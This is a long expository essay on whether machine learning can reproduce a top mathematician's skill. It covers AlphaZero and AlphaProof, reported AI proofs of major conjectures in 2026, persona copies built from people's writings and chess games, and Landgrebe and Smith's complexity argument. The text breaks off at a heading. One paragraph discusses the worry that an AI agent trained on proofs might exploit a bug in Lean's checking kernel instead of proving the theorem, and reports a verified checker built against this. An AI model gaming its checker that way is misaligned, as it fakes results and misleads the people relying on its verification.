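Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the second step. Ingenia's method has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof runs it on pairs that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those pairs. The proof shows that no tractable method can learn every distribution that a computer can quickly sample from, and researchers already knew that some simple functions, such as ciphers with a secret key, are too hard to learn. Someone with the key can write a short program that encrypts any message, but a learner who sees only messages and their encrypted versions has, as far as anyone knows, no practical way to find that program.

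Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which computers learned to do well years ago. It would even apply to learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would apply to these tasks as much as to human behaviour.

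Real learners succeed by using structure in their data. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable data. Learners also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to try some patterns before others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detected the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in one.

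One could defend the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ones that are too hard to learn from their outputs. Guerzhoy answers that learning an algorithm may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Published papers leave out most of the failed attempts that led to a proof, so a learner might find Tao's choices much harder to predict from his papers than from his notebooks.

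Guerzhoy's argument is more convincing. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour and a proof that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and nobody has either. Even then, a result about how difficulty grows with n would not determine how many examples it takes to learn one mathematician's skill. Children also learn to behave like people from a few years of experience. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then evolution has produced at least one set of inductive biases good enough for this learning.

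However, Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and evolution had far longer to search than any engineer will. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a program can exist even if no one can find it. But Ingenia has to imitate people, while someone who wants a mathematician as good as Tao can let a machine try its own proofs and have a proof assistant check them. Trained models have found new theorems, so part of the skill can be learned. It is less clear whether a machine can learn to choose problems this way, since a proof assistant can't check whether a problem was worth choosing.

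## Machines that learned mathematical skill from data and feedback

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, though nobody had written down how to find the proofs. Engineers had instead written a training procedure that mixes imitation with practice, and had run it on a huge collection of text and problems.

### Imitation and practice

A language model predicts text one short piece at a time. During training, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that actually comes next, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log₂ p. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,000. The procedure then changes each of the model's settings slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of pieces, the model can often continue a proof sensibly, which it could hardly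 do without learning some of the habits that produce proofs.

A model that only imitates also picks up people's mistakes, and it learns little about what people leave out of their writing, such as failed attempts. Practice can make up for some of this. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program scores the results. Suppose two of its ten attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is then 0.2. A common version of the procedure subtracts the average from each score, leaving 0.8 for the right attempts and −0.2 for the wrong ones. It then adjusts the model's settings to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Over many problems, whatever tends to lead to right answers becomes more common, even if nobody has identified it.

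If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. So a model can't learn to solve very hard problems just by training on them. It needs easier problems first, or a better way of searching for an answer.

### AlphaZero

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess by practice alone, starting with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network estimates how promising each legal move is, as a probability P, and who will win, as a number v between −1 and 1.

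AlphaZero then looks ahead. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the lines it has already explored through that move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is roughly constant. Suppose c is 1 and AlphaZero has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a Q of 0.2 and a P of 0.5, and AlphaZero has tried it 60 times, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.28. Move B looks worse, with a Q of 0.1 and a P of 0.3. But AlphaZero has tried it only 5 times, so it scores 0.1 + 0.3 × 10/6, or 0.6, and the search tries B next. If B keeps turning out badly, its score falls and the search returns to A.

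The training repeats these steps:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, searching before each move.
2. It records how often the search tried each move in each position, and who won.
3. The procedure adjusts the network so that P is closer to the proportions from the search and v is closer to the actual result.
4. The next game starts from the adjusted network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network learns from play slightly stronger than its own. After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, over 44 million games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero relied much more on its trained network to select which moves to examine.

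### Proofs as a game

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same idea to mathematics by treating a proof as a single-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, a move is one step in the proof assistant Lean, and the player wins when nothing remains. For example, to prove that the square of every even number is even, the player could first write the number as 2k, which leaves the player to prove that (2k)² is even. Lean either rejects a step or accepts it and computes what remains to be proved.

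Thomas Hubert and colleagues described AlphaProof's training in *Nature* in 2025. The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. This was far too little material for practice, so another model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants and practised on those first.

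At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. With a second program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours in total. A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores within the contestants' time limit and wrote their proofs in English.

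This kind of practice works only if the checker is hard to fool, because training would reward exploiting a loophole as much as writing a proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he still wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

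### A short procedure and a long list of numbers

AlphaZero's training procedure is an explicit rule that an engineer who can't play chess could follow to produce a champion chess program. Memorizing the rule doesn't make anyone better at chess, though. The skill is in the trained network, which consists of more than 20 million numbers and a simple program for multiplying and adding them. Large language models have far more numbers. Anyone with AlphaZero's numbers can calculate its next move, but they would learn almost nothing from reading them about why the move is good.

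So AlphaZero's skill has a complete formal description, and people obtained it without understanding it. The skill may even have a short description, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of chess, the training program and a record of the random choices would be enough to regenerate all 20 million numbers, given the chips to run the program. A language model can't be compressed in this way, because regenerating it would also take the text it was trained on, including the work of mathematicians that gave it much of its mathematics.

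### The results of 2026

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that resolving deep conjectures was "still currently out of reach of a completely autonomous AI", though they thought AI could soon greatly help people trying to do so. Later developments have made this view out of date.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start of the run of AI results in mathematics to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. On 7 September the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a result, with significant AI input, about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The next day OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow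 of a fluid with friction can break down at some point, forming a singularity, and OpenAI's answer is that it can. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, compared the moment to Deep Blue's match with Kasparov.

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its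 models found the proof on 18 October and formalised it in Lean the next day. The result also settles the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, both of which Tao has worked on.

On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states where a particular function can equal zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after volunteers had confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

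These results don't all count equally against the March view. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied much of the argument near the end, some of it in areas where he isn't an expert. The October papers are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone, although the Riemann proof is the most famous of the results.

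### Which parts of the ability machines have matched

Machines have matched or passed the best people at carrying out proofs. No mathematician has settled as many major problems in as many fields as machines have in a few months.

They are also good at checking proofs. Lean can check 17 million lines, which no person could do, and AI models can now check ordinary written proofs too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems AI models had helped them find.

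It is harder to judge how well machines guess which strategy will work. The September result on the Euler equations completed an approach that two other mathematicians had developed, as Tao noted at the time. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, described its strategy as one of those that experts thought might work. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is better evidence of originality. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. At first sight, Alpöge's proof draws on much of modern number theory, so it may well contain such a connection, but people will have to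 understand the proof before they can tell.

There is much less evidence that machines can choose problems. The results that made headlines answered questions people had already posed, and mathematicians have judged over decades that the famous conjectures are worth proving. The probabilist Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that OpenAI's October release claimed to prove every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. This is an impressive feat of proving, but he had picked the problems. AlphaProof does invent problems, but only to practise for one that somebody else has set.

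The machines have done worst at explanation. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "some tremendous ideas" in the October papers but called them "atrociously written", and added that some were wrong. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a written paper and a Lean proof, but according to Torres's summary of a later paper, the two don't correspond. If so, the Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Alpöge released no written proof of the Riemann hypothesis because his drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

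The explanations are improving quickly, with help from people. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide, written with three AI models, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others it doesn't yet prove. The November paper on the Euler equations, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, shows that a proof with heavy AI assistance can be readable.

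All of these projects still depended on people to explain the mathematics to other people. When Buckmaster went through the ideas of the September result with Tao by phone, Tao called the call "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

### Why proofs came first

Tao had planned his October lecture, *Math 2.0*, more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but recent events changed it significantly. The slides give three reasons why proofs suited machine learning. People agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it. A proof needs no laboratory or other contact with the physical world. There is also a large, high-quality body of mathematics to learn from, most of it already digital. Tao thinks AI companies put mathematics ahead of work that lacks one or more of these features.

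This explains most of the unevenness described above. A proof can be checked within hours, but it may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* makes the same point about science, where a better theory can at first make worse predictions and take decades to be vindicated. A model can't practise millions of times on a task that takes decades to score. Readers can rate explanations straight away, but they work slowly and disagree with each other, and a model might learn to sound clear without being clear.

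Tao also warned against overestimating this progress. He is right that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing, and that there is no limit to how hard a problem can be. But people haven't solved those problems either, so this doesn't distinguish machines from people.

### Answers and understanding

Five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution might settle the question but end its usefulness as a source of new ideas. Mathematicians mainly wanted the ideas they would have to develop to solve it. The answer itself would change little in weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well.

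In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede turn this worry into a claim about what it means to solve a problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians see why the theorem is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two usually came together in the past, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a real solution.

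This is a strict definition of "solution", and mathematicians haven't always applied it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a proof nobody understands is worth less to other mathematicians. Their second argument, that solving problems is only part of mathematics, doesn't depend on this definition. Even if AI supplied intelligible proofs, mathematicians would also want new concepts, new questions and links between fields.

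Calegari takes a similar but more cheerful view. He argues that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large network of conjectures in his own field, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. But he sees a danger that people will lose interest. In 1983 mathematicians announced a complete classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and most of them then moved on to other subjects, although rich questions remained. Calegari wants departments to hire people who return to such questions.

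Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, rates the machines' ability more highly. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), he reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas", beyond calculations or arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. He expects that mathematicians won't be able to keep up, and wants research groups to spend a term or a year studying a single set of AI-generated ideas, with AI's help. In his view, people are needed because they have to understand the results, whether or not machines also understand them.

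In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests giving compelling explanations the academic credit that has gone to new proofs. Doing so could also give AI companies something to train on, if mathematicians agreed on what makes an explanation good.

### The same skill or a different one

On one reading, the results of 2026 show that machines have reproduced part of Tao's ability at the type level. This requires only that they do the task as reliably as he does, by any method. Mathematicians themselves use very different methods, some of which they can't describe, and nobody concludes from this that some of them can't do mathematics.

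On the other reading, machines reach the same theorems by a different ability. Klowden and Tao noted in March that AI models could solve hard problems without reproducing practices such as trying special cases and then generalising. They also described a pattern of errors that no human expert makes, such as a sophisticated argument that treats all odd numbers as prime. A person who proves a major theorem can nearly always explain it afterwards and see what else the method might do. If machines can't, they lack something that comes with the human skill.

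The first version of the Riemann proof was hundreds of times longer than it needed to be, but people working with the same company's model cut it down in five days. That is hard to do without some grasp of the structure, so the original length is weaker evidence than it seemed that a machine was working through steps without understanding the overall argument.

The difference matters only if it shows up in what the machine does. If a machine finds proofs in an alien way but does it as reliably as Tao on problems that are new to both, it has the skill of finding proofs, and the October results make this the more convincing reading for that skill. If its way of working leaves it unable to pick a fruitful question or explain a result, it lacks those skills, and a test could show this without settling whether it "really" understands. None of this evidence bears on the tighter type, the ability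 to attack a problem the way Tao would, because nobody trained these systems to resemble him.

### Turning a learned skill back into ideas

People can recover some of what a trained model has learned. Lisa Schut and colleagues showed this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023. They looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

AlphaZero's search prefers some lines of play and rejects others, and its network produces a long list of intermediate numbers for each position it processes. The researchers looked for a small set of weights on those numbers that would give the preferred lines a higher total than the rejected ones across a group of positions. They treated each such set as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves after training on examples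 of the concept, which showed that the concept was teachable. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people.

Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied the moves that AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

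The grandmasters received examples, so their training was closer to an apprenticeship than to a list of instructions. But players can put some of the ideas into ordinary chess terms, and so state part of a skill that had existed only as millions of numbers. In a similar experiment in mathematics, researchers would look for the features that lead a model to rank one proof strategy above another, then test whether mathematicians who study examples choose better strategies themselves. This experiment would be much harder to run, because a proof strategy can take weeks to try, while a chess puzzle takes minutes.

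## Copies of one person made from writings and choices

Building a machine that works the way Tao does, and not just one that proves theorems, would require data about him. The easiest data to get are his papers, blog and other writing. A copy from records is a model trained on this kind of material to imitate one person, without a brain scan.

A copy of Tao could write so much like him that readers take its writing for his, predict which proof strategy he would pick, or solve the problems he can solve. A machine can do one of these without the others. A good parody can imitate a person's style without solving any problems, and an old colleague might predict which problems Tao will turn down without being able to solve the ones he accepts. The theorem-proving systems of 2026 solve problems that Tao had not solved, but nobody has shown that they can predict what he would do.

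### Sounding like a philosopher

Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether a copy could pass for the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and trained it further on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about two million words in all. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Participants saw all five answers and had to find Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

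The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to pick out his answers about 80% of the time. The 25 experts did so 51% of the time, and on two of the questions they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

GPT-3 was weak by current standards, so it is clearly possible to make a copy that sounds like a well-documented writer. But the experiment didn't measure whether the answers matched Dennett's views, and an answer in his style can still get his position wrong. This kind of copy is also easier to make convincing in philosophy than in mathematics, because nobody can check a paragraph about free will against an answer key, while one false step invalidates a proof even if it is written in Tao's style.

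### Predicting chess players

Chess is a better place to test prediction, because websites record every move of millions of games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program based on AlphaZero. Maia's network learns to predict the move a person made rather than the best move, and Maia doesn't search ahead. The original had a separate network for each level of playing strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest version, Maia-3, covers all levels with one network and correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves. No model could come close to 100%, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Maia-2* (2024) points out.

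These programs predict a typical player of a given strength. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fitted an early Maia to 400 individuals. For each player, they continued the training on 80% of that player's games and tested the result on other games. On average, the personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the best general model. The gain depended heavily on how much a person had played:

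| Games by the player | General Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, the personal model did worse than the general one, probably because it had learned the accidents of a small record.

The personal models can identify players by their moves. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players and checked which model predicted the moves best. This identified the right player 98% of the time, and slightly more often when they used only serious mistakes, so the models had also learned how each player tends to blunder. The success rate fell to 55% when the researchers used only moves after each side's fifteenth. That left fewer moves to compare, and only 0.02% of the positions had appeared in the training games.

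Later work needed much less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2% with only 20 games per player. Its program first learns how players with long records differ, then starts from the one a new player most resembles and adjusts to fit the new player.

Researchers have had more trouble copying the best players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did not get the same gains with grandmasters. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) fitted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The method may partly explain the small gain, because it adjusted only a short list of numbers for each player. It started from Maia-2's top category, which covers everyone rated above 2000, most of whom are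 far weaker than Fischer was.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, had more success with players' habits. Hanna copied eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen, from their games against players outside the group, then had the copies play each other and compared those games with 1,609 real games between the eight. With one method, the copies' openings matched the real ones better under the correct names than under any of the other 40,319 ways of assigning the names, which is unlikely to happen by luck. But players repeat and memorise openings more than any other part of the game, and the same method hardly improved the match in wins, draws and losses.

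### Predicting what people will answer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to copy 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on a long survey about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The participants also repeated the survey two weeks later, which showed how far people agree with themselves. The current version of the study, which uses a recent model, gives these figures:

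| Source of the answers | Share matching the person |
|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the share of answers the copies matched divided by the share people matched themselves when asked again, not the raw share of matches. In the newer figures, the interview-based copies match 69.4% of answers and people match 79.5% of their own, which gives 87%. Always giving the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, scores 75% by the same measure, so most of the 87% comes from the ways in which people are alike.

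Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' predictions were off by 0.29 on average with the interview and surveys, and by 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. So a detailed record of what people said about themselves helped predict what else they would say, but not what they would do when money was at stake. This is discouraging for a copy of Tao, because his advice about how to do research resembles an interview, while his choice of a proof strategy is more like a move in one of the games.

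A larger test of such copies, often called digital twins, found weaker agreement. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20, where 0 means the twins didn't track the differences between people at all and 1 means they tracked them perfectly. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close their answers were to the people's on each scale, was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with demographics alone and 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629.

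The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues compared people with each other on one question at a time, so a twin got no credit for knowing which answers nearly everyone prefers. Many of their questions were also less closely related to the twins' records. When they trained an ordinary statistical model on as many as 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, its correlation still stayed below 0.29. So some of the weakness comes from the records, and a better language model wouldn't remove it. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) concludes that researchers should test whether twins carry enough information about particular people, not whether their answers look human.

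### Telling a model to be an expert

The simplest way to make a copy is to start a language model's prompt with a sentence such as "You are Terence Tao". There is less evidence about prompts that name a person than about prompts that describe a kind of expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert prompts lowered a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 71.6% to 68.0%. Shorter prompts lowered the score less. On open-ended tasks, detailed expert prompts improved the answers in five of eight categories, including writing and reasoning but not mathematics.

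*Principled Personas* (2025) covers nine models and 27 tasks, with prompts ranging from general ("You are an expert in biology") to specific ("You are an expert in elephants"). Expert prompts usually helped or made no significant difference, so the harm to MMLU scores may not be typical. But irrelevant details about the expert sometimes lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points, and Tao's name would introduce many such details.

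Prompting a language model to answer as Terence Tao gives it no new knowledge of mathematics. At most, the prompt leads the model to use different approaches from its training, such as checking each step or explaining an idea before proving it. This might help on some problems. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same problems with Tao's name in the prompt, with "an expert mathematician" instead, and with neither.

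### How much Tao has written

A copy of Tao could be trained on roughly 10 million words of his writing, which is less than one might expect. This estimate relies on guessed averages. If Tao has written or co-written 400 papers averaging 10,000 words, they total 4 million words. His blog, which he started in 2007, plausibly adds 3 million. He often posts whole lectures there, and Schwitzgebel's blog, kept since 2006, runs to over a million words. Tao's books might add another 2 million, for a total of about 9 million, although some of them reprint blog posts.

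That is five times what Schwitzgebel and colleagues had for Dennett, so it should be enough for a copy that sounds like Tao. But it is tiny compared with what a language model trains on. GPT-3's training data had hundreds of billions of words, tens of thousands of times as many as Tao's writing. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word pieces, or roughly 11 trillion words, about a million times as many. Most of Tao's writing is public, so large models have probably trained on it already.

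At about one bit per character, 10 million words of Tao's writing would hold about 6 × 10⁷ bits. That is less than 1% of the 10¹⁰ bits of behaviour that a person produces in 50 years at the rate Zheng and Meister estimated.

The missing part of the record matters more than its size suggests. It includes failed attempts, ideas Tao dropped after an hour, problems he considered but didn't pursue, and his conversations with other mathematicians. When a paper has several authors, readers usually can't tell who came up with the strategy.

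Tao's papers would give a model far fewer choices to learn from than a chess player's games do. If each of 400 papers revealed ten choices of strategy, the record would contain 4,000 choices, nearly all of them good. A chess player who has played 1,000 games has made about 40,000 moves, including bad ones, and that was too few for the personal Maia models. The method that needs only 20 games would be hard to apply to mathematics. It relies on long records of many other players, and nobody has comparable records of how other mathematicians choose.

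Some better records exist. In 2013 Tao led Polymath8, in which mathematicians worked together in public blog comments to reduce a bound on the gaps between primes. The comments include mistakes and abandoned ideas. Mathematicians who work with AI systems now also produce long logs of their failed attempts. If Tao consented to their use, his logs could be more useful for making a copy of him than another hundred papers.

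### Why new problems are the hardest to predict

A copy does best on choices that its subject has made many times. Suppose that in some kind of situation a typical expert chooses method A 30% of the time and Tao chooses it 90% of the time. One simple way to combine what is known about both is to count the typical expert as ten imaginary cases, three of them A, and add Tao's own cases:

Estimated chance that Tao chooses A = (times Tao chose A + 3) / (Tao's cases + 10)

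If the record has 90 similar cases and Tao chose A in 81 of them, the estimate is 84/100, close to the truth. If it has one such case and he chose A, the estimate is 4/11, or 36%. If it has none, the estimate is 30%, the same as for anyone else. Language models don't apply this formula, but Peng and colleagues found a similar pull toward the general answer in their twins, whose answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues' newer results did not show this pull on survey questions for the copies with the richest records. A research problem unlike anything in Tao's papers would be a case with no record, so the copy would do what a typical expert does, whereas exceptional skill consists largely of doing better than a typical expert.

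Another difficulty, which more data of the same kind would not remove, is that a strong player's move often depends on working out what would follow from it. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely in each position, had a chess engine calculate how good each was, and trained a small network to predict the player's choice from each move's likelihood and quality. For players rated above 3000 in fast online games, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Adding information about each player's style raised it by only another 0.2 points. Carlson concludes that calculation is a large part of what imitation misses at the top. Undetected cheats using an engine would produce the same pattern, which is a real worry because automated and flagged accounts made up more than three-quarters of the raw data at that level before Carlson removed them. But the same approach also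 worked in Go.

To predict what Tao would do on a hard problem, a copy would have to work out much of what he would. It would therefore need a good deal of his skill, most of which would have to come from somewhere other than his papers.

### Copying the mistakes

Suppose Tao picks the better of two strategies 90 times in 100. A perfect copy of him would also score 90. A copy that matches his choice 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, would score 74, because it would repeat 72 of his 90 good choices and avoid 2 of his 10 bad ones. A model trained on which strategy led to a proof is not limited to Tao's score, because its training doesn't reward repeating his errors.

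Like the formulas fitted to clinicians, a copy can avoid its subject's occasional slips by always making that person's most common choice, but it would still repeat the mistakes the person makes every time.

Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to predict human moves and to play strongly. They trained one version to predict people, which became Maia-3 and is meant to reproduce human errors. Training the design on games that a strong engine, Leela Chess Zero, had played against itself added over 100 rating points to Leela, enough to score about 64% against the older version. Leela then beat Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, in several tournaments. Hanna had to add some engine strength to the copies of Carlsen and the others, so part of their skill did not come from the players' records. The program used Stockfish to assess each likely move and cut the odds of playing a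 move by a factor of about seven for every pawn's worth of advantage it lost.

A copy built on a strong language model may have the opposite fault. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to know more and reason better than the people they stood for. A copy of Tao built on one of the best models of 2026 might prove a theorem that he could not and still be a poor copy of him. To find out what his record contributed, researchers would have to give the same problems to the same model without the record. If both versions solved equally many, the skill would have come from the general model. The record might have more effect on which problems the copy chose, since general training provides little feedback on that choice.

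## The argument that a brain is too complex to model

Much of Tao's skill was never written down, so a copy made from his records would lack it. A brain emulation might have it, because it would reproduce whatever in his brain produces the skill. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build such an emulation. Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They accept that the brain is entirely physical. They argue from the mathematics of systems such as the weather and the stock market, whereas Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem.

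### The premises

Their target is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that is at least as intelligent as people or copes with the world at least as well. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. To build an AGI, engineers need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, they need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
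4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them, and an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and think engineers can't match even the general intelligence of a crow.

The model in the third premise has to be "synoptic" and "adequate". The philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes the definitions of both terms in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A synoptic model is one that people can use to engineer a system or part of it, or to emulate its behaviour. An adequate model meets the requirements people built it for. It can contain errors if they are too small to measure or don't matter for the purpose. For example, a tide table that is a minute out is adequate for planning a walk on the beach.

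"Complex" is a technical term too. Its opposite is a "logic system", whose behaviour people can predict from equations. The solar system comes close to being one, according to Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics*, because gravity explains nearly all of its motion. In a 2023 review of the book on Philosophie.ch, Simon lists its seven features of complex systems:

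1. They evolve. An economy loses old industries and gains new kinds of work.
2. Their elements interact in ways that depend on what each element is. In a cell, an enzyme may switch on one protein and ignore the rest.
3. Several physical forces act at once. Gravity pulls a raindrop down while electrical forces hold it together.
4. They are non-ergodic, which means that an average over many possible histories doesn't predict a single one.
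5. They are driven. A steady supply of energy, such as an animal's food, keeps them from settling down.
6. They depend on context, and their boundaries keep moving. The air that a storm draws in becomes part of the storm.
7. They are chaotic, so tiny differences grow. If two double pendulums start from almost the same position, they soon swing quite differently.

### Averages and single histories

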